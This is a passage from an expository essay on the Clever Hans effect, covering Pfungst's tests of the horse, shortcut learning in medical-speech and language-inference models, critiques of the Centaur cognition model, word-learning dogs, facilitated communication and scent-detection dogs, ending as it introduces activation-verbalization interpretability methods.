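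Some of Hans's defenders could also be expected to object that he used to think, and that the investigators had trained him during the experiments to watch people instead. Stumpf answered this objection in his report of December 1904, which Pfungst's book reprints. He wrote that Hans was still solving decimal fractions and finding dates for von Osten as brilliantly as ever, and had recently done so before a large audience. He called the claim that Hans now used an essentially different method "nothing but a bare assertion".

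Stumpf's reply shows that the performance had not suffered, but a stubborn defender could accept this and say that only the method had changed. A better answer is that the weakness existed before the experiments that were supposed to have caused it. Schillings and Pfungst ran the first tests in which nobody present knew the answer in the second half of September and the first days of October, while Stumpf was out of Berlin and before the detailed investigation began. The results led Schillings to give up his belief that the horse was thinking. Von Osten's circle had also noticed earlier that Hans did badly with questioners who did not know the answer, and already had an excuse for it.

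### Features a network has but does not use

An experimenter can sometimes intervene directly on an artificial network to distinguish the cues it relies on from those it can detect. In an image classifier, most of the layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to classify the picture. A network may therefore compute the intended feature but give it very little weight.

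The fruit grower's model learned that yellow light means a bruise. Suppose that one of its features is 1 in yellow light and 0 in white, and another is 1 when there is a brown patch on the apple. The last layer gives the light a weight of 5 and the patch a weight of 1, and classifies an apple as bruised if the total is above 3. A bruised apple in white light scores 1 and is classified as sound. A sound apple in yellow light scores 5 and is classified as bruised. The second feature still detects every bruise, so these two errors don't show that the model is unable to detect bruises.

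Last-layer retraining uses this possibility. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as Deep Feature Reweighting. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the method as retraining only the final layer on a small balanced set of examples. For the apples, yellow light would be equally common with sound and bruised fruit in this set. The light no longer helps to distinguish them, so its weight falls towards zero and the weight of the patch rises. With a weight of 0 for the light and 5 for the patch, the model sorts all four combinations correctly. Since the earlier layers have not changed, the features must already have contained the information about bruises.

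Drenkow and colleagues used the same technique on their skin-cancer models to look for an unintended cue, the year of the photograph. Failure to find a cue is harder to interpret than success, whether or not the cue is intended. The features may lack the information or hold it in a form that weighting and adding cannot extract, or the balanced set may be too small.

The balanced set is hard to assemble in practice, because somebody has to know whether each image contains the unintended cue and find enough images in which the cue and the label disagree. Delzer and Bender compared several correction methods under deliberately harsh conditions, with little data and a very strong spurious correlation that was also present in the validation images, which are used to choose between versions of a model. Some of the methods need labels for the cue, and they tested these with both the true labels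 and labels from SpRAy, a tool that groups images by which regions influenced the model's decision. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the disagreeing images were very rare. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than methods that don't, such as last-layer retraining. The most consistent method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds altered versions of the training images to break the spurious correlation. So although last-layer retraining can reveal an ability that a network isn't using, it is not necessarily the best way to make the network rely on that ability.

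### A dog that passed

A century after Hans, a border collie named Rico raised a similar suspicion. His owners said that he knew the names of more than 200 objects, mostly toys and balls. According to Scientific American's *Monday Pets*, they began training him when he was ten months old. They placed objects around a room, asked him for one and rewarded him with food or attention if he brought it. The owners knew which object was correct and could see it, so Rico could have earned his rewards by watching them, much as Hans had.

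Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004), in *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog*, tested Rico with 200 objects, randomly divided into 20 sets of ten. The owner waited with Rico in one room while an experimenter laid out a set in the next. The experimenter then joined them and told the owner to ask for two randomly chosen items, one after the other, which Rico had to fetch from the other room. He brought the right item 37 times out of 40, compared with about four expected by chance.

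The owner knew the word but not where the object lay, like Pfungst's questioner in front of the placards, and could not see Rico while he chose. The test fell slightly short of Pfungst's strictest rule, because the experimenter had laid out the objects and was in the room when Rico set off. Still, it is hard to see how the experimenter could have conveyed one position among ten to a dog who then had to go next door. The test had no paired trials in which the owner knew the location, but it hardly needed them, because Rico did not fail. Pfungst needed his informed trials to show that Hans was willing and able to perform, so that the horse's failures in the other trials meant something.

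Later researchers have also withheld the answer from the questioner. In *Word learning dogs (Canis familiaris) provide an animal model* (2021), six more border collies had to fetch named toys from among 12 to 20 at a time in an area their owners could not see, and all six did better than chance. *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)* (2023) used the paired design again, with more ordinary dogs that responded to only a few words. A panel blocked the owner's view of the two objects in one condition and was absent in the other.

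Rico's 37 correct choices show that he connected particular sounds with particular objects. Kaminski and colleagues also claimed that he could work out the name of a new object by exclusion and still fetch it four weeks later. They put one new toy among seven familiar ones and had the owner ask for it by a word Rico had never heard. Hiding the toys from the owner does not rule out every other explanation for his success. Pilley and Reid, in their work on another border collie, Chaser, recount two objections from the psychologists Markman and Abelev: nobody had checked whether Rico simply preferred new things, and the reward for his first correct choice could have taught him the object's name before the later test. Another dog, Bailey, passed both the exclusion test and the later one, but failed repeatedly when she had to choose between two objects whose names she had apparently learned this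 way.

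## Removing the intended signal to see whether a model still scores

Hans tapped the right number even when the questioner only thought of the question. A questioner could also send him to a blank placard. In his introduction to Pfungst's book, Stumpf reports that Schillings found he could even "ask the impossible". This strengthened Schillings's new view that some kind of suggestion was at work.

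In these trials the tester knew the answer but the intended cue was missing, so Hans must have got the answer in some other way. The machine-learning counterpart is the *partial-input test*, in which the experimenter removes the intended cue from the input and checks whether the model still scores well.

The experimenter can run this test by training a new model on incomplete inputs or by giving incomplete inputs to a model already trained on complete ones. If the developers of the invented X-ray classifier black out the lungs in every image and train a new model on the result, it can still reach 75 per cent by recognising the portable machine. A model already trained on the complete images that uses only the cloudy patch would fall to 50 per cent on the blacked-out ones. Training a new model therefore measures how well the rest of the image predicts the label in that dataset, while testing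 the existing model measures how well that model performs using only the rest of the image.

### Diagnosing patients from silence

Dementia affects language and memory, so researchers have tried to detect it from recordings of speech. The largest public collection for this purpose is the Pitt corpus, in which patients and healthy volunteers describe the same drawing. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a speech network called wav2vec 2.0 to tell the two groups apart. It got 97.2 per cent right, whereas the same method got about 80 per cent on other collections.

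The researchers suspected that something other than speech was helping the original model. They extracted the stretches in which nobody was talking and joined them. A new model trained on the first 35 seconds of this silence got 98.9 per cent right.

They repeated the test on a Mandarin collection and on ADReSS and ADReSSo, two sets that research competition organisers had made from Pitt recordings by removing noise and evening out the volume. They also removed noise from the Pitt and Mandarin recordings.

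| Recordings | Right from all the audio | Right from silence only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, noise removed | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0% | 57.3% |
| Mandarin, noise removed | 80.7% | 58.8% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% |

Accuracy on the silent parts of the Mandarin recordings was close to the 59 per cent that a model would get by always answering "healthy". If removing the noise had damaged the speech, accuracy on the full Mandarin recordings should have fallen, but it hardly changed. The large fall on the Pitt recordings therefore points to background noise that differed between patients and volunteers.

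In another experiment that supports this, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the participants' own speech and then gave it only the interviewer's voice. It identified the participant's group correctly 83.1 per cent of the time. The interviewer's voice carries no symptoms of the participant's dementia, so the model must have picked up something the two voices shared, such as room noise. Part of the result could also come from interviewers talking differently to confused patients, an involuntary cue much like von Osten's, but the same experiment gave only 64.1 per cent in the Mandarin collection.

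When Liu and colleagues wrote, 543 papers had cited the Pitt corpus. Many of the best results on its original recordings are now hard to interpret, because a model could have reached them without any speech.

*All I Hear is Noise*, the September 2026 audit, extended the test to five other collections. For each one, the researchers trained classifiers on the first second of the recordings, on the silent parts, and on the whole recordings. They did this with and without noise removal, using three ways of turning sound into numbers. No speaker appeared in both training and test data. The researchers chose the first second because it often contains no speech. In two of the collections, a speech detector found none there in about 85 per cent of the recordings.

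The table gives their results for the original recordings with features from wav2vec 2.0, as weighted F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A group's F1 score combines the share of its members that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's guesses for that group that are correct. The weighted score is the average of the groups' F1 scores, with each group weighted by its size.

| Collection | Speakers | What the classifier decides | First second | Silence | Whole recording |
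|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 15 | Dysarthria (impaired speech) or not | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DAIC-WoZ | 275 | Depression or not | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | 112 | Parkinson's disease or not | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| MDVR-KCL | 37 | Parkinson's disease or not | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | 128 | Where the recording took place | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

According to the audit, silence often did as well as the whole recording or better, but it gives no chance levels for comparison. About 76 per cent of the DAIC-WoZ participants were not depressed, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would get a weighted F1 of about 0.66. The classifier scored only slightly higher on whole recordings, at 0.74. Silence matched that score mainly because the classifier had learned little from the speech.

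The TORGO result looks more like the one from the Pitt corpus, but it comes from testing on only about three people, a fifth of the 15 speakers. The researchers found that loudness mattered most to the TORGO classifier, and loudness could reflect how far each person sat from the microphone. When they evened out the volume, silence still gave a score of 0.92, so loudness was not the only cue.

In MDVR-KCL, the classifier scored clearly worse on silence alone than on the whole recording with all three kinds of features, as expected if it relies on the patient's speech. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the classifier had to identify the recording site instead of a diagnosis. It succeeded using silence alone, which shows that silence can reveal the site. That would become a shortcut to the diagnosis only in a collection where the site is correlated with the illness.

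Neurovoz may be the most worrying case, although its numbers are less striking. The two groups are nearly equal in size, so guessing would score about 0.5, and its makers report that they recorded everyone in the same conditions with the same equipment. But models still scored between 0.65 and 0.71 on silence, depending on the features. After noise removal, they scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on silence and still scored between 0.68 and 0.74 on whole recordings. This is a weaker version of the pattern in the Pitt corpus. The researchers did not identify the source of the clues in any of the collections, and they say their results do not show that all of the performance comes from such clues.

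### Benchmarks without the question or the picture

The same test works on any task where the answer should depend on a part of the input that can be removed. *All I Hear is Noise* cites work by Haynes and colleagues on models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Covering the lungs made no difference to the score for some of these models.

Language researchers took up the test in 2018 for a task called natural language inference. A model reads a premise, such as "A woman is playing the violin on a stage", and must decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it, or could be true or false. To build the standard collection of examples, SNLI, paid workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. A quick way to contradict the violinist premise is to write "Nobody is playing music", and anyone who sees a hypothesis beginning with "Nobody" can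 then guess that it is a contradiction without seeing the premise.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got about 67 per cent of SNLI right and about 53 per cent of MultiNLI, a more varied collection. Guessing would get about a third right. One of the best models of the time, given both sentences, got about 86 per cent of SNLI right, but only about 73 per cent of the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. Also in 2018, Poliak and colleagues tested ten collections in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* and found that classifiers given only the hypothesis did better on several of them than always choosing the most common label.

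Those classifiers had to learn the clues from thousands of training examples. Current language models can do something similar on multiple-choice tests without being trained on the test. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the answer options from three tests but withheld the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored higher than always choosing the most common answer would have, in one case by 33 percentage points.

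Some of this success may come from carelessly written options. In reading tests, for example, "All above choices are correct" is often the right answer, and Liu and Ding note in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) that models trained on such tests learn to choose it even when it is wrong. But Balepur and colleagues also found that models could sometimes work out what the question had been. If the options are Mercury, Venus, Saturn and the Moon, the question is probably which of them is not a planet. A model that answers "the Moon" this way has bypassed the question, but it needed some knowledge of astronomy to do so. In a 2025 follow-up, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur and colleagues studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the question was removed, reasoning improved the score about half the time, and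 the models often tried to reconstruct the question in their written reasoning.

It is harder to say how far a score should fall when the signal removed is a picture. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on illustrated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, got about 81 per cent right with the images and about 68 per cent without them. Guessing among the five options would give 20 per cent. Much of the score without images is legitimate, because the text may describe the patient's age, history and symptoms, from which a good doctor could often name the disease. The researchers therefore also selected 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 still got about 38 per cent of these right without it. The model may have remembered published cases, favoured common diagnoses,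 or found hints in the text that the clinicians had missed, and the score alone cannot separate these explanations.

### Centaur without its experiments

In 2025 *Nature* published a paper by Marcel Binz's research group on Centaur, a language model meant to predict people's behaviour in psychological experiments. The group started with Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Psych-101 records each participant's session as text, with the instructions followed by what the person saw, chose and was told on every trial. Centaur predicted the next choice better than most of the specialised models psychologists had built for single experiments, and the group presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

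In most of the experiments, Centaur is supposed to use the task, meaning the instructions, what the participant saw and the feedback. But the text also includes the participant's earlier choices, and people tend to be consistent. Researchers score each prediction by its negative log-likelihood, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice. Lower is better, and giving each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. If a participant presses the left button nine times out of ten, a program that always gives "left" a probability of 0.9 averages 0.33, less than half that score, without any information about what the buttons do.

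In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could outperform the specialised models even without a task description. In other tasks, they removed the earlier choices instead, and Centaur did worse than those models. Liu and Ding, at Zhejiang University, pointed out that Centaur might still have inferred the task from the remaining text, so they ran their own tests on the four tasks in which it had best matched human behaviour.

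Liu and Ding tested Centaur in three conditions. They removed the instructions but kept the record of the trials, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J for every choice, whatever the rest of the text said. With only the choices left, Centaur still predicted significantly better than the specialised models on two of the four tasks. With no instructions, or with the misleading ones, it beat the specialised models on all four tasks and the original Llama model on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

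The result with only the choices is good evidence that a large part of Centaur's advantage over the specialised models doesn't depend on information about the task. The evidence about instructions is weaker. In one task, participants learn which trees grow well in which garden, and a typical line of the record describes a tree, the button the person pressed, and the points they got or would have got. Most readers could work out the task from a page of this. The order to output J is also a doubtful test for a model that predicts people. The record shows a participant who kept choosing as usual, and a good forecaster would conclude that they were ignoring the order.

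Centaur did, however, predict significantly better with the complete text than in any of the three altered conditions, on all four tasks. Liu and Ding acknowledge this and suggest that the complete text may simply have resembled its training data. Live Science asked Centaur's authors about the critique for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no reply by publication.

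Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a larger test on smaller relatives of Centaur, which they had trained on the same data. They removed information step by step in 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' predictive success remained:

R = (ln *k* − loss with part of the text) / (ln *k* − loss with all of it)

Here *k* is the number of options, "loss" is the negative log-likelihood, and ln *k* is the loss from guessing. R is 1 if the removal leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if the model falls to chance. With two options, a model whose loss rises from 0.49 to 0.59 has an R of one half.

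| What the model gets | R, averaged over 27 experiments |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Instructions cut to a list of the possible responses, and details replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Only the earlier choices and the list of possible responses | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions reduced the models' performance only slightly, which agrees with Liu and Ding. Removing the details of what people saw and were told eliminated nearly all of it. Oh and Gobet conclude that earlier choices alone do not account for the models' performance. Xie and Zhu had found otherwise, which Oh and Gobet attribute to the small number of tasks in that study, since earlier choices alone were enough on some tasks but not on average.

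Their result shows that these models depend on the content of the experiments, but it does not show that the earlier choices contain little information. A program that gave every option the same probability would get an R of 0. The models did worse than this, so they must have been making confident wrong predictions, probably because the masked text looked unlike anything in their training. A new model trained only on the sequences of choices might do much better, and testing one is necessary to find out how much information the sequences contain. Oh and Gobet also never removed the earlier choices while leaving everything else in place, so they did not measure how much the models rely on those choices. A smaller model may also behave differently from Centaur.

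Another experiment in the same paper tests more directly how the models use the earlier trials. In one task, people see three objects and pick the odd one out, and each trial is independent of the last. Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction, and the predictions hardly changed. In another task, people choose between money now and more money later, and each offer depends on the person's previous answer. Shuffling did change the predictions in this task. If a model merely continued recent runs of button presses, shuffling should have changed its predictions in both tasks.

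A model that predicts one choice at a time can always use the real person's earlier choices. Musslick (2025) therefore distinguishes predicting the next response from producing a whole sequence of choices unaided. If Centaur has to complete an experiment by itself, it has only the task and its own earlier choices to work from. A model could predict well and still behave implausibly when it has to produce every choice itself.

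### What a surviving score shows

If a model still scores well with the intended signal removed, it can reach the answer without that signal. It may still use the signal when given the complete input, just as a student who could guess the answer to the question about the planets from its options will still read the question if it is on the page.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this for language inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They tested RoBERTa, a model trained on data known to contain clues in the hypotheses, on 600 examples with edited premises. Each hypothesis still suggested its usual label, but the new premise could make a different one correct. RoBERTa was able to use the premise and override the label that the hypothesis suggested.

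The score without the intended signal still limits what the full score can show. If a classifier gets 67 per cent of SNLI right from the hypothesis alone and a model gets 86 per cent with both sentences, only the 19 points in between are evidence that the model uses the premise. Even that assumes no better classifier could get more out of the hypothesis. The silent recordings from the Pitt corpus show how much the choice of classifier can matter. Using standard measurements of the sound, Liu and colleagues got between 80 and 88 per cent right, depending on the classifier, while wav2vec 2.0 got nearly 99 per cent from the same silence.

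For the same reason, a score that collapses does not prove that the dataset is free of clues, because a more capable model might have found one. There may also be a clue that no part of the input contains by itself. Suppose the workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to copy words from the premise when writing a sentence that followed from it. A program could then answer "follows" whenever the two sentences shared many words, without understanding either one. A test with only the hypothesis or only the premise would miss this shortcut, since counting shared words requires both.

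Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built artificial datasets with clues of this kind, which a model could easily use when given the complete input but could not detect from only part of it. They also found such clues in SNLI, a real dataset. When they added simple patterns from the premise to a hypothesis-only model, it solved 15 per cent of the examples that researchers had regarded as hard because the hypothesis alone did not reveal the answer.

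The experimenter needs a conflict trial to find out what a finished model relies on. This trial puts the intended signal back but makes it point to a different answer. On a multiple-choice test, the experimenter keeps the options the same and rewrites the question so that a different option is correct. With the Pitt corpus, researchers could lay a patient's speech over the background noise from a healthy volunteer's session. A model whose answer changes with the question or the speech is using the intended signal, even if it could have scored well without it.

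## Giving the tester and the subject different answers

Pfungst and Stumpf once stood side by side to the right of Hans, each thinking of a different number. In ten such tests, the horse always tapped Pfungst's number. When Stumpf thought of 5 and Pfungst of 8, Hans went past 5 and stopped at 8. When Stumpf thought of 7 and Pfungst of 4, Hans stopped at 4. When Stumpf thought of 6 and Pfungst had not chosen a number, Hans went on to 35, apparently waiting for Pfungst to move. Stumpf got his 6 after Pfungst walked away, but failed again when Pfungst came back.

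A horse equally likely to follow either man would pick Pfungst's number ten times in a row only about once in a thousand sets of ten trials. Pfungst concluded that only one person at a time could influence Hans, and that this was the person who had more control over him when working alone.

Both men knew an answer, so withholding it from one of them would have shown only that the other man's knowledge was enough. Giving them different answers showed which man the horse was following. This design can also distinguish a subject that follows the tester from a confused one that answers at random, which a trial with an ignorant tester cannot do. Suppose the card shows a number from 1 to 10. If the tester has not seen it, both kinds of horse will be wrong about nine times in ten. If he has a particular wrong number in mind, the follower will tap that number perhaps 95 per cent of the time and the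 confused horse only 10 per cent. One such answer is therefore 9.5 times as probable from the follower as from the confused horse, and two are about 90 times as probable.

This method works only if the two answers differ. Count Matuschka once asked the horse Hans a series of questions while von Osten stood behind him, and Hans got them all right, including 7 times 7. Both men knew that the answer was 49, so Pfungst could not tell from the taps which man the horse was following. He had to judge by where the horse was looking, which was at von Osten.

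A single tester can also give two conflicting cues. Pfungst once meant to send Hans backward to the right but said "left" by mistake, and Hans stepped back to the right. This was one accidental trial, but it fits the many trials in which Hans did as well with silent questions as with spoken ones. Researchers set up similar conflicts for language models, for instance by reversing a cue in the training data or stating a wrong belief in the prompt.

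### Who was typing

*Facilitated communication* is a way of typing for people who speak little or not at all, many of them autistic or intellectually disabled. A facilitator supports the person's hand, wrist or arm while the person points to letters on a keyboard. The facilitator is supposed to steady the hand and draw it back after each letter, without choosing the letters. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* (2021) traces the practice to Rosemary Crossley's work in Australia with teenagers who had cerebral palsy. Douglas Biklen of Syracuse University introduced it to the United States in 1989.

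People who had never seemed able to read began to produce whole sentences, sometimes almost at once. One girl with cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability typed that she wanted to leave her institution and go to school, and a court then allowed it. Other typed messages accused parents or carers of sexual abuse, so it mattered whether the person or the helper was choosing the letters.

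Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication*, tested this with nine helpers and the 12 most competent users of the method in an institutional autism programme. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, an article on a website that opposes the practice, reports that the programme belonged to the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, whose staff had taken up the method with enthusiasm. It also reports that the helpers firmly believed in the method and told the participants that the main purpose of the project was to show other people that it was real.

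The researchers used a screen so they could show the participant and the helper different pictures of familiar objects. The participant then had to type what was in their own picture.

| Condition | Participant saw | Helper saw | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper ignorant | A picture | Nothing | No correct names |
| No physical help | A picture | Nothing | No correct names |
| Same pictures | A picture | The same picture | Some correct names |
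| Different pictures | A picture | Another picture | The only correct names were for the helper's picture |

The critics' article counts 180 trials without one clearly correct answer to the participant's card. That total must leave out the trials with identical pictures, because the pairs named some of those correctly, as Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) note in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*. Many wrong answers were unintelligible or were words unrelated to either picture. If Wheeler and colleagues had run only the first condition, a defender could have said that the participants knew the words but froze. Freezing could explain a blank or nonsensical answer, but not why a participant who saw a cup would type "key" when only his helper had seen a key.

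According to the critics' article, the result devastated the helpers, who had not known how much they were influencing the typing. Psychologists attribute such influence to *ideomotor* movements, small muscular actions that a person makes while thinking of something, without intending or noticing them. Von Osten's nods were also ideomotor. The helpers probably influenced the typing through touch, although a helper who can see the keyboard could also guide the hand by resisting it as it moves toward a wrong letter.

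### Eleven children in Finland

Single cases can't rule out that the method works for somebody else, so Saloviita and colleagues tested every child known to use it regularly in the schools of a Finnish city of about 200,000 people. The 11 children were aged 7 to 15 and had used it for one to three years. School staff considered six of them intellectually normal or even superior because of what they had typed.

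In the reading test, the researcher gave the child a slip of paper with a word or short phrase on it and gave the helper another slip. The two slips matched on four of the 15 occasions. In a second test, the child and the helper saw different pictures. In a third, the child had to describe a picture that the helper had not seen. The helper got one word that was loosely true of the picture, such as "sleeps" for a sleeping rabbit. The researchers counted the child's answer as correct only if it also mentioned the rabbit.

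| Test | Answers | Matched what the child saw | Contained what the helper saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, same words | 28 | 18 | The same 18 |
| Reading, different words | 72 | 2 | 35 |
| Naming a picture | 34 | 0 | 13 |
| Describing a picture | 35 | 0 | 14 |

In the last of these tests, one child typed that a girl was sleeping in bed and that it was night. Four answers mentioned a girl and none mentioned a rabbit. The helpers seem to have taken the single word they knew and imagined a likely scene around it. This is stronger evidence than a match alone because it also shows where the invented details came from.

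The helper's word appeared in 49 per cent of the reading trials with different slips, and the shared word in 64 per cent of those with matching slips. This difference is weak evidence that seeing the word helped the child a little. Even if every trial were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six, and the trials were not independent, because the same few children did all of them.

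Across all the tests, 81 of 100 answers were correct when the helper knew what the child had seen, compared with 3 of 190 when the helper did not. One of those three was "pocketknife", which the helper had seen in an earlier test. The same pair had just typed "pocketknife" for a ball, so the helper was probably guessing. Another was a partial match, "boy", for a slip that read "a boy eats". The third is harder to explain. The child's slip had the Finnish word for "watch", and the helper's had the word for "jewel". The child first typed "end of writing", then typed the word for "watch" correctly when the researcher asked him to go on. One such success in 190 trials could be a lucky guess or a glimpse of the child's slip.

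The researchers also asked the children to type their own names while the helpers kept their eyes closed, and none of them could. When a researcher then turned the keyboard face down without telling the helpers, two children turned it back over, and the others kept tapping the blank surface while their helpers guided them. At least two of the children could read and write short words without help, and the method harmed them. Shown a teddy bear eating honey, one girl typed nonsense with her helper, then wrote "Teddy eats honey" by herself, missing only a space.

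### Anxiety, style and spelling boards

Biklen and other defenders objected that controlled tests are unnatural and make people anxious. Biklen also suggested that autistic people may have trouble finding an exact word on command, or may suffer from dyspraxia, a difficulty in starting and stopping deliberate movements. Saloviita and colleagues designed their tests around these objections. The researcher was the school's speech therapist, whom the children knew, and most of the tests took place in her usual room. She did not use a screen, which might have seemed strange, but hid the slips or asked the helpers to close their eyes. A helper could have cheated by peeping, but that would have raised the children's scores, which were close to zero. She also accepted approximate answers, and found that eight of ten children could, without help, point to all ten pictures she named.

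Anxiety is an even weaker explanation for answers that match the helper's slip. In the reading test, matching and differing slips came in the same session with the same people, and nobody told the children which kind they had. Anxiety would have had to come and go depending on what the helper knew, like Hans's supposed bad moods, and also make the child type a word he had not seen.

A more careful defender could say that the children were able to spell but gave way to the pressure of the helper's hand. A similar objection had some force for Hans, because the disputed claim was that he could calculate, and he might have had that ability without using it. With facilitated communication, the claim is that the typed words belong to the disabled person. That claim fails if the words come from the helper whenever the two know different things, whatever the person could do in other circumstances.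 The children also failed in the trials in which the helper saw nothing, when there was no competing word to give way to.

Before the main experiments, *A Study of Facilitated Communication in Virginia* (Virginia Department of Rehabilitative Services, 1994) recommended that state agencies offer the method. The task group behind the report reasoned that, without conclusive data, one should make the assumption that will do the least harm if it is wrong, and it thought refusing a person a voice was much more dangerous than offering a method that might disappoint. This argument assumes that the person is no worse off if the method fails. But the same report mentions several abuse charges, made through the method, that turned out to be untrue. If the helper is writing the messages, people also stop trying to infer the person's own wishes from his behaviour, because they believe he has already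 stated them.

Defenders have also cited the typed texts as evidence. Biklen pointed to spelling mistakes and turns of phrase peculiar to each user, and to information that the helper could not have known. Saloviita and colleagues answer that typing with a guided hand could itself produce odd spellings, and that nobody had controlled what the helpers knew. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* (2023) compared writing styles and found traces of both the user and the helper. It concluded that the two create the text together, but acknowledged that its analysis could not show which of them contributed any particular content. Style is weak evidence about who meant a message, because a user's unsteady hand can affect the text even if the helper chooses the words.

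Saloviita and colleagues list the studies published between 1999 and their own. All those that controlled what the helper knew found against the practice, while all those that only observed people typing found in its favour. One research group rejected the method on the basis of its controlled trials but defended it from clinical experience. Hemsley and colleagues (2018) systematically reviewed the work published since 2014 and found no new evidence that disabled people wrote the messages.

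The current dispute is largely about newer techniques, such as the *rapid prompting method*, in which the helper usually holds up a letter board and prompts the person without supporting the hand. Defenders of the older practice had always hoped to reduce physical help in this way. In *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, Heyworth, Chan and Lawson (2022) describe support ranging from holding the hand to merely being present, with the aim that the person eventually types alone.

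A helper who no longer touches the speller can still give cues by sight and sound. The helper can tilt the board, look towards a letter, or say "keep going" until the finger reaches the right one. A 2024 study by Okoli, Olson and Adekanye found that people's answers became more accurate the longer they had used rapid prompting. *Critiques of Pro FC Articles*, from the same critical website, replies that this would also happen if people gradually learned to follow prompts, as Hans did. It adds that nobody has published a controlled test in which the user has to convey something the helper does not know. Such a test would take an afternoon. The helper and the speller could look at different pictures, as in 1993, and a speller who typed the name of his own picture several times would show that the answers were his.

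### Alerts at the red paper

Police dogs that search for drugs or explosives also work beside a person who may think they know the answer. The handler decides where to lead the dog, watches for the trained response, such as sitting down, and announces an alert. In *Handler Beliefs Affect Scent Detection Dog Outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) gave handlers a false belief and looked at where the alerts occurred.

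The researchers tested 18 dogs with their handlers. Each pair searched twice under each of four conditions, for a total of 144 searches, and none of the search areas contained drugs or explosives. In two conditions the researchers put up a piece of red paper and told the handlers that it marked the location of a scent. In one of these two, they also hid food and toys at the marked place to tempt the dog. In the third condition they hid food and toys but put up no paper, and in the fourth they used neither.

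The right answer was always to report nothing, but the teams did so in only 21 of the 144 searches and reported 225 alerts in total. The average number of alerts was similar in all four conditions, probably because the handlers expected to find something everywhere. The paper mainly affected where they reported alerts. In the marked areas, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere, and the paper influenced them more than the food and toys did.

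Dogs have no reason to associate red paper with drugs, so the location of these alerts suggests that the handlers influenced the results. The experiment does not show how, because the handlers themselves reported the alerts. A handler might have slowed down at the paper and so prompted the dog to sit, which would be an involuntary cue like von Osten's. Or he might have mistaken an ordinary sniff for an alert because he was expecting one. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by filming the dogs and asking people who do not know where the paper is to judge whether each dog alerted.

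Another weakness is that the study used no real scent. Every alert was therefore an error, which simplified the scoring, but the study could not show how often these dogs would have found drugs that were there. The most informative search would have put a real scent in one place and the paper in another. A dog that went to the scent while its handler expected an alert at the paper would have shown that it could follow a scent despite its handler's cues.

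### A model that describes another model

The speaking half of the brain can misreport the other half, much as a helper misreports a silent typist. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recall a test of a patient whose surgeons had separated the two hemispheres. Researchers showed a chicken claw to the left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snow scene to the right. The patient then chose matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The left hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it made up a reason from what it had seen.

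Researchers now face a similar risk with language models that describe the inner workings of other models. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which people cannot read directly. In *activation verbalization*, researchers feed the activations of one model into a second model, which answers questions about them in ordinary English. They hope to learn what information the first model contains or what it is doing, including things its own answers would not show.

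The describing model is a language model with extensive knowledge of its own, so a correct description may come from that knowledge or from the model being described. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these sources for two methods. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into the describing model, usually without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts all the activations from one layer into a model trained to answer questions about them.

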